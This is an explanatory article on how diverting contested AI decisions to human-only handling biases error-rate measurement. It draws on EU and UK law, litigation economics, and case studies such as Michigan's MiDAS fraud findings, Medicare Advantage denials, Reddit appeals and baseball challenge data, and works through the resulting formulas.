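# Selection bias when contested AI decisions are diverted to human-only handling

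## What happens to a case and its data when an AI decision is contested?

Organisations use AI models to decide whether a post stays online, whether a bank lends to someone, or whether a benefit claim looks fraudulent. The people affected can often ask for a human to review the decision. Some organisations then give the case to staff who work without the model, and remove it from the data they use to monitor the model and train its successor. If people contest wrong decisions more often than right ones, the remaining cases make the model look more accurate than it is. Statisticians call this error selection bias. It comes from how cases enter or leave the data, so collecting more cases in the same way does not remove it.

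A case is *contested* when the affected person appeals an AI decision or objects to having AI decide. *Human-only handling* means deciding a case without using the model's output. *Diversion* means moving contested cases to human-only handling and removing them from the model's monitoring and retraining data. These two steps are separable, since an organisation can have a human decide a case alone and still keep the case for measurement.

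### Terms for errors

An *adverse decision* is one that goes against the person, such as a removal, a denial, or a fraud finding. For a moderation model, a "positive" is a post that the model marks for removal, so a *false positive* is a removed post that broke no rule, and a *false negative* is a rule-breaking post that stays up. *Precision* is the share of removals that were right, and *recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the model caught.

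A hypothetical platform has 10,000 posts, of which 1,200 break the rules. Its model removes 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. That makes 100 false positives and 300 false negatives, so precision is 90% (900 out of 1,000) and recall is 75% (900 out of 1,200). Unless stated otherwise, the *error rate* is the share of adverse decisions that were wrong by the organisation's own standard. Here it is 10%, or one minus precision. The textbook "false positive rate" is instead the same 100 mistakes divided by the 8,800 harmless posts, or about 1.1%.

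Suppose 200 of the 1,000 authors appeal and reviewers overturn 80 removals. The *reversal rate*, the share of contested decisions that reviewers overturn, is 40%. If the reviewers judged every appeal correctly, then 20 of the 100 wrong removals remain among the 800 that nobody contested, which gives a *residual error rate* of 2.5%. The same model then has an error rate of 10% across all removals, 40% among contested ones and 2.5% among uncontested ones.

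### A removed post

Suppose the platform's model gives a post a score of 0.93 for hate speech, and the platform removes anything above 0.90. The first record is the prediction, which consists of the post, the score, the threshold, the model version and the time. Most of the later records result from the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services (Council of the European Union, 2022).

Article 17 requires the platform to send the author a statement of reasons. The statement covers what the platform did to the post, the facts it relied on, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground, and the author's options for redress. It does not have to include the score. Article 24(5) also requires the platform to submit the decision and the statement, without personal data, to a public database managed by the European Commission.

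The author then has at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the complaint creates another record. The platform replies with a decision and the reasons for it, and must reverse the removal without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. An author who still disagrees can go to a certified outside dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform, or to a court. At least once a year, the platform publishes total complaints and reversals, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated tools. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from the complaint and reporting duties unless their platform is very large.

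People who reported a post can use the same complaint system when the platform leaves the post up, so the appeal records can also include false negatives that somebody noticed.

These articles require many records, but none requires the platform to link the complaint's outcome to the score of 0.93. The database entry covers the original removal, and the reversal may appear publicly only as part of a yearly total.

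### A refused loan

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with an estimated chance of defaulting above 10%, and its model estimates 12% for one applicant, based on their application and credit file. A "positive" here is a predicted default, and a false positive is the refusal of someone who would have repaid. The lender has a record of the inputs, the estimate, the cut-off and the refusal.

The organisation then owes the applicant an explanation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives a loan example in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). The applicant in that example might need to know which data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The ICO also recommends a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision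 points.

The applicant replies, perhaps with payslips that the system never had. The lender has a month to act on the challenge, and can take two more if it is complex or if the applicant makes several requests. There should be a separate record of how the human reviewed the decision, and the new decision completes the file.

Only a loan that the lender grants produces a repayment history. If the reviewer upholds the refusal, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers use the term *selective labels* when an earlier decision or choice determined which cases in the data have a known correct answer. A reviewer of a loan can only make a second prediction, whereas a reviewer of the removed post can read it and judge it against the rules.

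### Appeal, objection and opt-out

In both examples so far, the appeal comes after the decision. The model has already produced its output, so the organisation only has to keep it. The author or applicant also knows the result when choosing whether to appeal. This makes *selection on the outcome* possible, where wrongly decided cases are more likely to leave the data than correctly decided cases that look alike to the model.

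An objection before the decision can stop the model from being used at all. According to the ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, an organisation asked not to make an automated decision should reply in writing, with reasons, normally within a month. If it agrees to the request, it need not produce a prediction. The person objecting has not seen a result, so the objection can be linked to the model's mistakes only through what the person expects of the model, for instance because it failed them before.

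A standing opt-out also covers later cases. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding 2022 policy document that is now archived, let people opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative where appropriate, and separately let them appeal a result they had already received. One opt-out can remove a series of cases, both rightly and wrongly decided, so the gap in the data depends more on who opts out than on which decisions were wrong.

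### Four fates of the data

Whichever way the contest arises, the organisation ends up in one of four positions.

| What the organisation holds | What it can still work out | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and verdict, linked | Whether the model agreed with the reviewer on this case | Nothing about this case |
| Prediction and verdict, never linked | Total adverse decisions and total reversals | Which predictions were wrong |
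| Human verdict only | What staff decided | What the model would have decided |
| Neither in usable form | At most, that a case existed | Both sides of the comparison |

With linked records, the organisation can sort the model's mistakes by score, model version and type of case, and retrain the model on the corrected answers. No data is lost, but contested cases are still an unusual sample, so their 40% reversal rate is a poor guide to the other 800 removals.

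Engineers can still calculate a minimum error rate from unlinked records. On the invented platform, 80 of 1,000 removals were reversed, so the error rate is at least 8% if the reversals were right. But the engineers cannot tell whether the 80 cluster in one language or score range. The model's log also still lists those 80 posts as removed. Worse, if the training process treats past removals as confirmed violations, the next model will learn from these mistakes as if they were correct decisions.

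If an objection or opt-out succeeds, or the organisation deletes the model's output during an appeal, the case has a verdict but no prediction. The verdict can still serve as a training example if the inputs survive, but it cannot be used to evaluate the model. *Shadow scoring* would supply the missing prediction by running the model on the case and storing its output for measurement only, hidden from the person deciding. Whether this is lawful after an objection is a separate question.

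When the organisation may use neither record, it cannot use the case for monitoring or retraining. This also affects the detection of *drift*, a change over time in the cases a model receives (input drift) or in the correct answer for a given kind of case (concept drift). Inputs alone can reveal input drift, but detecting concept drift generally requires verdicts, and the verdicts on contested cases are often the only ones a human has produced.

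### What the rules on human review require

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on contract or consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express a view, and a way to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus, so the 2016 wording described here may have been amended since.

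Under Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, platforms must have appropriately qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and may not take those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

Both provisions require a human to be involved, but neither prohibits the reviewer from looking at the model's output, so human-only handling goes further than they require. They also don't require the organisation to delete the case from its data.

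British guidance encourages organisations to keep data from contested cases. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* tells them to record every decision an AI system makes, whether the person asked for human intervention or contested the decision, and whether the organisation changed it as a result. If staff regularly change decisions, the ICO suggests adding the corrected ones to fresh training data. That page predates a 2025 reform of UK law, but the ICO's newer draft keeps the advice to monitor and analyse the outcomes of human reviews. The White House blueprint likewise called for staff to enter the new decision into every component of the automated system.

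The UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. When such a decision is significant, the organisation must inform people about it, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome. These are mostly rights to respond after a decision has been taken. The new articles contain no general right to refuse an automated decision in advance, although they restrict such decisions when sensitive data are involved. The ICO's guidance on applying them, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), was a consultation draft.

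Two prominent US state regimes, Colorado's new act and California's regulations on automated decisions, were not yet in force in December 2026. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for both. Colorado's governor signed the act in May 2026 to replace an earlier AI law that had never taken effect. A pending lawsuit by x.AI could still delay the new act at the time, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

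The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, describes a right to request meaningful human review and reconsideration after an adverse outcome. But companies owe the review only where it is commercially reasonable, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* adds that many industries are exempt and that individuals cannot sue. The implementing rules were still an interim draft in late October. At that time, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

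### Objection and restriction

Data become unusable through a different set of rights, which an organisation can easily confuse with the right to human review. Article 21(1) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people object to the processing of their data on grounds relating to their particular situation, but only where the organisation relies on a public task or its own legitimate interests. An applicant cannot use this right against a lending decision if the lender processes the application because a contract requires it. If the lender later reuses the file to retrain its model and relies on legitimate interests to do so, the applicant can object to that reuse. The applicant might therefore appeal a refusal without objecting to the retraining, or object to the retraining without appealing.

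After a person objects, the organisation must stop processing their data unless it needs the data for legal claims or demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests. If the objection is to direct marketing, the organisation must stop using the data for that purpose, with no weighing of interests.

Article 18 entitles a person to have their data restricted while the organisation examines an objection under Article 21(1), or while it checks data whose accuracy the person disputes. An applicant who appeals by claiming that the lender has the wrong income figure could trigger a restriction on that figure, which a request for human review alone would not do.

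The organisation may store restricted data. Any other use needs one of four justifications:

- the person's consent
- legal claims
- the protection of another person's rights
- important public interest of the EU or a member state

Routine model monitoring does not fit easily under the last three grounds, so consent is the practical option. The restriction is temporary in these situations, and the organisation must inform the person before lifting it. But if the monitoring team samples cases monthly and never goes back to older ones, a restriction of a few weeks leaves a permanent gap in the monitoring data.

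If the objection succeeds, the person can demand erasure under Article 17. That right also has exceptions, including for legal obligations, legal claims, and statistical purposes that erasure would seriously impair. Article 17 does not specify whether routine monitoring of a model is a statistical purpose. The ICO reasons that erasing one person's training data is unlikely to matter, because enough data from other people will remain. This is sensible for scattered requests, but much less convincing if the people who ask are disproportionately those whom the model got wrong.

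### The reviewer's verdict

All of these comparisons treat the human verdict as the correct answer. Strictly, the verdict is a *reference standard*, a term from medical testing for the best available judgement to score a test against. Reviewers make mistakes, and when one upholds a wrong removal, that removal is recorded as correct.

Reviewers who can see what the model decided will probably be influenced by it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that most research finds people unable to perform the oversight such policies require. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly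 when the suggestions were wrong. Both works deal with people who oversee a system as it produces its output. An appeal reviewer knows that the decision has been contested and may be warier, so the size of the effect may differ. Hiding the output would remove this influence but would not prevent the reviewer's own errors.

A reversal can also be right when the model's decision was the best one possible from the data it had. The ICO wants reviewers to consider any new evidence from the person alongside the data that the system used. If an applicant's payslips overturn a loan refusal, the refusal was wrong by the lender's own standard, but no model could reliably have predicted that from the original file. A lender that retrains on the case needs to store the payslips too, or at least a flag that new evidence changed the decision. Otherwise the training data will pair the corrected decision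 with inputs that don't explain it.

In a *random audit*, experts re-review randomly chosen decisions, whether or not anyone contested them. The sample does not depend on who complains, but the results still depend on fallible reviewers. A random audit also cannot replace an appeal. According to the ICO, spot checks do not satisfy the right to human intervention, because the affected person must initiate the review.

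## Are contested cases the ones the model gets wrong?

On the invented platform, 40% of contested removals were wrong, compared with 2.5% of uncontested ones. In practice, the gap can be that wide or close to zero, because the choice to contest depends on much more than whether the decision was wrong.

### Why people contest, and why they don't

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, a study in the sociology of law from the early 1980s, William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described how disputes begin. A person has to notice an injury, hold someone responsible for it, and then ask for a remedy. Many people with a grievance never ask for a remedy.

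People rarely contest AI mistakes that benefit them. An applicant whose loan the lender wrongly approved has no reason to complain, and neither does a fraudster whom the model missed. Apart from people who report posts on a platform, nearly everyone who contests a decision was hurt by it. Some people who are hurt never find out about the decision, because the letter went to an old address or the organisation didn't send one.

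For someone who knows about the decision, an appeal is roughly worthwhile when the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of winning, exceeds the cost of appealing. Suppose an appeal takes an afternoon that the person values at $100. Appealing is then worthwhile for a $5,000 benefit if the chance of winning is above 2%, but for a $120 benefit the chance must be above about 83%. The same model, making the same mistakes, would therefore have a lower reversal rate when the stakes are high than when they are low. People decide based on the chance they think they have, which may be far from the real one.

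The contested pool therefore includes obvious mistakes, such as a cake photo that a platform removed as pornography, and borderline cases that two careful reviewers might decide differently. It also includes hopeless appeals from people who had little to lose by trying.

A model can get a case wrong even when the case isn't hard for it, meaning that the score isn't close to the threshold. The cake photo, for example, may have scored 0.99. A monitoring team that assumes the diverted cases were close calls will look for the missing errors in the wrong score range.

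### Priest and Klein's theory of disputes

Economists have a formal theory of which disputes reach a verdict. George Priest and Benjamin Klein published it in 1984 in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. In their model, a plaintiff and a defendant each estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, and each estimate contains some error. A trial costs more than a settlement, so the two sides settle unless the plaintiff is considerably more optimistic than the defendant. They go to trial when

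(P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub>) × J > C − S

Here P<sub>p</sub> and P<sub>d</sub> are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, J is the sum the court would award, C is the combined cost of a trial and S is the combined cost of settling. If J is $10,000 and a trial costs $3,000 more than a settlement, the plaintiff's estimate must be more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant's for the case to go to trial.

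Gaps that wide are rare in clear cases. If the defendant is obviously at fault, both sides will put the plaintiff's chance near 100% even if each misjudges the facts a little. Close to the legal standard, the same small misjudgement can move an estimate from 30% to 70%, so the disputes that reach trial cluster there. If both sides have the same amount at stake, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% as the estimates become more accurate and trials become rarer, whatever share of all disputes plaintiffs deserved to win.

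If appeals against AI decisions worked this way, the reversal rate would be almost useless for estimating the error rate. A model that was wrong 2% of the time and one that was wrong 30% of the time could both have reversal rates near 50%.

Priest and Klein recognised, though, that the 50% prediction can fail when one side has more at stake. A company that worries about precedent, for example, has more at stake than a single plaintiff. It will settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the others, so plaintiffs will win less than half of the trials. Steven Shavell's *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (1996) goes further, showing that any win rate can arise when one side knows more about the case than the other.

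A more basic problem for AI decisions is that the theory depends on bargaining. After a platform removes a post, the author alone chooses whether to appeal. The two sides don't negotiate, so no settlement stage filters out the obvious errors. Health insurance is a partial exception, since a doctor can sometimes get a denial changed with a phone call before anyone files an appeal. Priest and Klein's warning that a reversal rate describes only the disputes that got that far still applies, but their prediction about which disputes those are applies less easily.

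### Michigan's fraud findings

The best evidence on uncontested decisions comes from a rule-based system rather than a learned model. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and punish benefit fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules called logic trees and was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* in a lawsuit over the system. The case is useful here because the state later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed.

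According to the court, MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had said, and automatically sent the claimant a questionnaire if the two didn't match. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If they missed the deadline, the system issued a default finding that they had deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant denied any intent. After a fraud finding, the claimant had 30 days to appeal before the agency began collecting the money, if necessary from tax refunds and wages.

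The bankruptcy lawyer Gerdes (2016) calculated in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* that a $6,000 overpayment could become a $30,000 debt, because penalties reached four times the overpayment. If high stakes and error drove people to appeal, we would expect nearly everyone with a false finding to have appealed.

Few people appealed their fraud determinations. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the results of its review in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period. The agency reviewed another 62,784 that nobody had appealed and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

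| Fraud findings | Cases | Share that did not stand |
|---|---|---|
| Not appealed, computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Not appealed, investigator also involved | 22,589 | 44% |
| Not appealed, total | 62,784 | about 70% |
| Resolved on appeal | 4,955 | 64% to 92%, from a separate audit |

The range in the last row comes from a February 2016 report by Michigan's Auditor General. Judges affirmed only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). The other 92% included findings that judges modified or sent back to the agency, so they can't all be counted as wrong. According to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan’s jobless benefits program*, judges reversed or dismissed 64%. The audit came out eighteen months before the agency finished its review, so its percentages may not describe exactly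 the same 4,955 appeals.

Even with that uncertainty, the uncontested findings were about as bad as the contested ones. Only 7% of the cases in the two groups together were appealed. An analyst who treated every unappealed finding as correct, and every finding that judges did not affirm as an error, would have estimated an error rate of about 7%. The review's estimate was ten times that. The analyst's estimate would have been falsely reassuring because it left the unappealed findings unchecked. Diverting the appealed cases would have done little harm by itself, since a random audit of the remaining cases would have come within two percentage points of the overall error rate.

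### Why so few people in Michigan appealed

Many claimants did not know there was anything to appeal. The agency often made its findings long after people had stopped claiming benefits, and sent them to online accounts they no longer checked or addresses where they no longer lived. Kohl writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency treated a finding as final after 30 days even if the claimant had never received it. The court noted that the notices mentioned the 30-day limit but left out the right to appeal late for good cause.

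One plaintiff in the case had moved before the questionnaires went out. The agency billed her for more than $32,000 and took nearly $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. She said she learned of the findings only when she tried to file a new claim in 2017. Her case also shows how uncertain the correct answer can be. She conceded that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake, and she had earlier signed a settlement with the agency in which she admitted fraud.

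In Michigan, missing the agency's letter led to a fraud finding, because the rules treated a failure to respond as guilt, and it also kept the claimant from appealing. Gerdes quotes a second state audit, from April 2016, which found that in 46 of 60 sampled fraud findings, the claimant had not answered the agency's first request for information. Claimants who didn't respond were especially likely to receive a false finding and especially unlikely to contest it, contrary to the usual assumption that contested cases are the ones the model gets wrong.

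The same audit found that the notices gave neither the reasons for a finding nor the facts behind it, so even claimants who opened them had no good way to judge their chance of winning.

### What a reversal meant in Michigan

The 70% figure needs some care because the agency reversed findings for different reasons. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a breakdown for some of the cases that involved staff. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter to show that they had worked in a week when they reported no wages. After the US Department of Labor disallowed that method, the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures,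 which employers often failed to do. A reversal of this kind means that the agency could not prove fraud, which does not establish that the claimant was innocent.

Another 15% of the reversals followed new information from the claimant, and 7.5% followed information that reached the agency after its decision. Only 5% involved no overpayment. The agency also said in the completed review that most reversals concerned people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore much better at detecting overpayments than fraud, and an analyst who scored it on overpayments would get a far lower error rate from the same files.

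The difference between 85% and 44% is also weaker evidence for human involvement than it looks. The cases that reached an investigator may have differed from the others from the start, so the investigators' work may not account for the whole gap.

Partial reviews can mislead as well, because the first cases an organisation re-examines are also a selected sample. An early state review of some of the cases found 93% of them wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. Kohl later applied that figure to all of the more than 60,000 findings, although the full review had found 70% wrong.

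FOX 17 reported that judges also sided with the agency in only 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud. The agency's low success rate in fraud appeals may therefore be partly due to who appealed, or how poorly the agency prepared for hearings, rather than to the fraud rules.

### Medicare Advantage denials

The pattern is very different in American health insurance. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide government-funded coverage, mostly to people over 65. Insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it.

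The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined how many of these insurers' denials were wrong in a 2022 report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns About Beneficiary Access to Medically Necessary Care*. Investigators drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts examined the case files, and physicians reviewed the medical records where necessary. Investigators estimated that 13% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Some insurers had applied stricter clinical criteria than Medicare's, for example by requiring an X-ray before an MRI scan. Others had asked for more documents when the file already contained enough.

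Appeals suggest a much higher figure. An earlier inspector general report found that insurers overturned 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed between 2014 and 2016. The health policy organisation KFF put the rate at 82% for prior authorization denials in 2023, when patients and providers appealed about 12% of them. The 2019 rate was probably similar, which would make it about six times the inspector general's 13%.

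Selection must explain part of that gap. Many of these appeals are handled by doctors and their staff, who know the coverage rules and can tell which denials are likely to be overturned. Michigan's claimants had no comparable help and often received no notice.

New evidence probably explains another part, since an appeal can include test results or a letter that the insurer did not have when it refused. The insurer may also concede because fighting the appeal would cost more than paying. The inspector general's reviewers checked only whether the request met Medicare's rules. The 82% and the 13% are therefore based on different definitions of a wrong denial as well as different sets of denials.

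Neither number is an error rate for AI. Insurers issue many denials through staff or simple fixed rules, and the published totals do not separate these from denials that involved a model.

### The 90% figure for nH Predict

Plaintiffs in a prominent lawsuit over one insurer's model presented the reversal rate for appealed denials as the model's error rate. The model, nH Predict, comes from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth and estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the estates of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the company used the model to cut off care and that the model had a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. In the same complaint, they said that only about 0.2% of policyholders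 appeal.

The appeal rate and the share of appeals that succeed barely narrow down the error rate. If patients appeal 0.2% of denials and win 90% of those appeals, the appeals show that 0.18% of all denials were wrong. The unappealed 99.8% could all be right or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

The 0.2% is questionable for these patients. It is close to the appeal rate KFF found in a different market, the insurance plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. Using the 12% from Medicare Advantage instead would still leave a wide possible range, from 11% to 99%.

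nH Predict estimates a patient's length of stay, and UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. If a reviewer ends coverage on day 14 and a judge restores it, the reversal shows that the coverage decision was wrong, but not necessarily that the prediction was. Checking the prediction would require comparing it with the care the patient turned out to need.

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge ruled on which claims the law allowed and made no finding about the model's accuracy.

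### A longer appeal form on Reddit

The comparisons so far are between institutions that differ in many ways at once, but a field experiment on Reddit changed only the appeal process. Shubham Atreja, Jane Im, Paul Resnick and Libby Hemphill built AppealMod with the help of volunteer moderators and described it in a paper of the same name. The system asked banned users for more information before a moderator would see their appeal. The researchers tested it for four months in a community of over 29 million users, randomly assigning users to the longer process or the usual one.

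Most users in the longer process gave up. Moderators saw only 30% of the initial appeals, and less than 10% of those with abusive wording. Yet they granted roughly the same number of appeals as in the control group.

If the number of successful appeals stays the same while the number of appeals that moderators see falls to 30% of its earlier level, the reversal rate more than triples. For instance, it rises from 5% (50 of 1,000 appeals) to 17% (50 of 300). The bans were no better or worse than before because only a form had changed, so a monitoring team that used the reversal rate to measure quality would have raised a false alarm.

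The result also suggests that friction can screen out hopeless appeals with little harm to deserving ones, at least in this community. But the totals may be equal only because some users with good cases gave up while others won by explaining their cases better on the form. The bans also came from the community's moderation, not specifically from an AI model, and being banned from a forum is a smaller loss than being refused medical care. People with more at stake might persist through a longer form, or they might be too ill to complete it.

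### Unequal access to appeals

People differ in how likely they are to appeal a decision and win. Property tax assessments closely parallel AI decisions, because assessors commonly estimate home values with statistical models and owners can appeal the result. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) found that Black and Hispanic owners in the United States faced a tax burden 10% to 13% higher than white owners for the same public services. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, minority owners were also less likely to appeal, less likely to win when they did, and typically received smaller reductions when they won. The owners most disadvantaged by the assessments were therefore underrepresented among successful appeals.

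Even people with insurance often do not know that they have a right to appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey of insured American adults, about 60% either did not know whether they could appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, or believed they could not.

When one group has better access to appeals than another, the contested and uncontested cases can suggest opposite biases in the same model. Suppose a model makes 1,000 adverse decisions about each of two groups and gets 100 wrong in each, so its error rate is 10% for both. People in the first group contest 60 of their wrong decisions, people in the second contest 10, and nobody contests a correct one. In the appeal records, the model appears to make six times as many errors about the first group. If the organisation diverts the contested cases and measures the model on the rest, the error rate is about 4% for the first group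 and 9% for the second, so the model appears to favour the first group.

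## How wrong is an error rate measured without the contested cases?

The size of the bias depends on three numbers: the true error rate e, the chance a<sub>1</sub> that someone contests a wrong adverse decision, and the chance a<sub>0</sub> that someone contests a correct one. These also determine the residual error rate of the cases an organisation kept and the reversal rate of the cases it diverted, which are the two figures it is likely to have.

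### The two formulas

A share e of all adverse decisions is wrong, and people contest a share a<sub>1</sub> of those. Contested mistakes therefore make up e × a<sub>1</sub> of the total, and uncontested mistakes make up e(1 − a<sub>1</sub>). Right decisions split in the same way, into (1 − e)a<sub>0</sub> contested and (1 − e)(1 − a<sub>0</sub>) uncontested. If reviewers judge every contested case correctly, then

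reversal rate = e × a<sub>1</sub> / [e × a<sub>1</sub> + (1 − e)a<sub>0</sub>]

residual error rate = e(1 − a<sub>1</sub>) / [e(1 − a<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − e)(1 − a<sub>0</sub>)]

Suppose a platform makes 100,000 adverse decisions, 10,000 of them wrong. Authors contest 50% of the wrong decisions (a<sub>1</sub>) and 5% of the right ones (a<sub>0</sub>).

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
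| Contested | 5,000 | 4,500 | 9,500 | 52.6% |
| Uncontested | 5,000 | 85,500 | 90,500 | 5.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 10% |

After diversion, the monitoring team has only the uncontested cases. If experts re-review a random 1,000 of them, the team can expect an estimate of about 5.5%, little more than half the true error rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.1% to 6.9%. Re-reviewing 10,000 narrows the interval to between 5.1% and 6.0% but does not remove the bias.

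The formulas are easier to understand as odds. Across all decisions, the odds that a decision is wrong are 1 to 9. Contesting multiplies these odds by a different amount in each group. Among contested decisions the multiplier is a<sub>1</sub>/a<sub>0</sub>, which is 10 here. Among uncontested decisions it is (1 − a<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − a<sub>0</sub>), or about 0.53. Both multipliers equal 1 only when a<sub>1</sub> = a<sub>0</sub>, so the bias disappears only when people contest right and wrong decisions equally often.

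The next table keeps the true error rate at 10% and changes only who contests.

| a<sub>1</sub> | a<sub>0</sub> | Share contested | Reversal rate | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 13.5% | 66.7% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 52.6% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.5% | 18.2% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | about 1% | 52.6% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% | 18.5% | 2.7% | 11.7% |

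The reversal rate can be high even when diversion has barely changed the monitoring data. It depends on the ratio of a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>0</sub>, so it stays at 52.6% when both fall to a tenth of their earlier values. The residual error rate then rises to 9.6%, because few mistakes have left the data. Diversion can hide at most a share a<sub>1</sub> of the error rate. If people contest one mistake in ten, the monitoring figure is too low by at most a tenth of the true rate.

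In the last row, people contest right decisions more often than wrong ones, so the error rate in the remaining cases is higher than the model's true error rate. This could happen if people affected by wrong decisions tend not to receive the decision letters. In Michigan's fraud findings, wrong and right decisions were contested at close to the same rate (a<sub>1</sub> = a<sub>0</sub>). The Medicare Advantage figures (82% of appeals overturned, 13% of sampled denials wrong) would imply that a<sub>1</sub> was about 30 times a<sub>0</sub>, if both percentages used the same definition of a wrong denial.

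### Two groups with the same true error rate

Suppose the 100,000 posts removed above were all in English, and the platform also removed 100,000 posts in Swahili, again with 10,000 mistakes. The notices quote the rules only in English, so few Swahili-speaking authors can tell when a removal was a mistake. They contest 10% of the wrong removals and 5% of the right ones.

| | English posts | Swahili posts |
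|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Measured by the monitoring team | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| Measured by the appeals staff | 52.6% | 18.2% |

The model appears to make nearly three times as many mistakes on English posts as on Swahili posts in the appeal records, but 1.7 times as many on Swahili posts in the monitoring data. If the platform has kept the verdict and language of each contested post, it can combine the two sources and get an error rate of 10% for both languages.

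The truth about uncontested cases is rarely known, but in baseball it can be reconstructed. Since the 2026 season, Major League Baseball players have been able to challenge an umpire's ball or strike call, and a camera system then gives a binding ruling. Here a human decides and a machine reviews, the reverse of the platform's arrangement, but the cameras also track unchallenged pitches. *Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) used the tracking data to assess 143,126 calls from 983 games. Players challenged 4,516 of these calls, about 3%, and won 2,468 of the challenges. The paper also estimated how many runs each correction was worth on average.

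| Runs per game, both teams | Batting side | Fielding side |
|---|---|---|
| Value of all correctable calls | 0.700 | 0.648 |
| Recovered through challenges | 0.181 | 0.271 |
| Left uncorrected | 0.519 | 0.377 |

Wrong calls hurt the batting side 8% more than the fielding side. Counting only successful challenges would suggest that the fielding side was hurt about 50% more, while counting only the remaining mistakes would suggest that the batting side was hurt 38% more. As in the invented example, the two partial records lead to opposite conclusions about which side was hurt more. Catchers were also far more successful challengers than batters over the whole season (Blum, 2026, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*).

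The comparison has limits. The values are measured in runs, so a side can lose more from a few important calls than from many trivial ones. Unlike most people appealing a benefit decision, players also have a reason to save their challenges and let some obvious mistakes stand, because each team starts with only two and loses one whenever a challenge fails.

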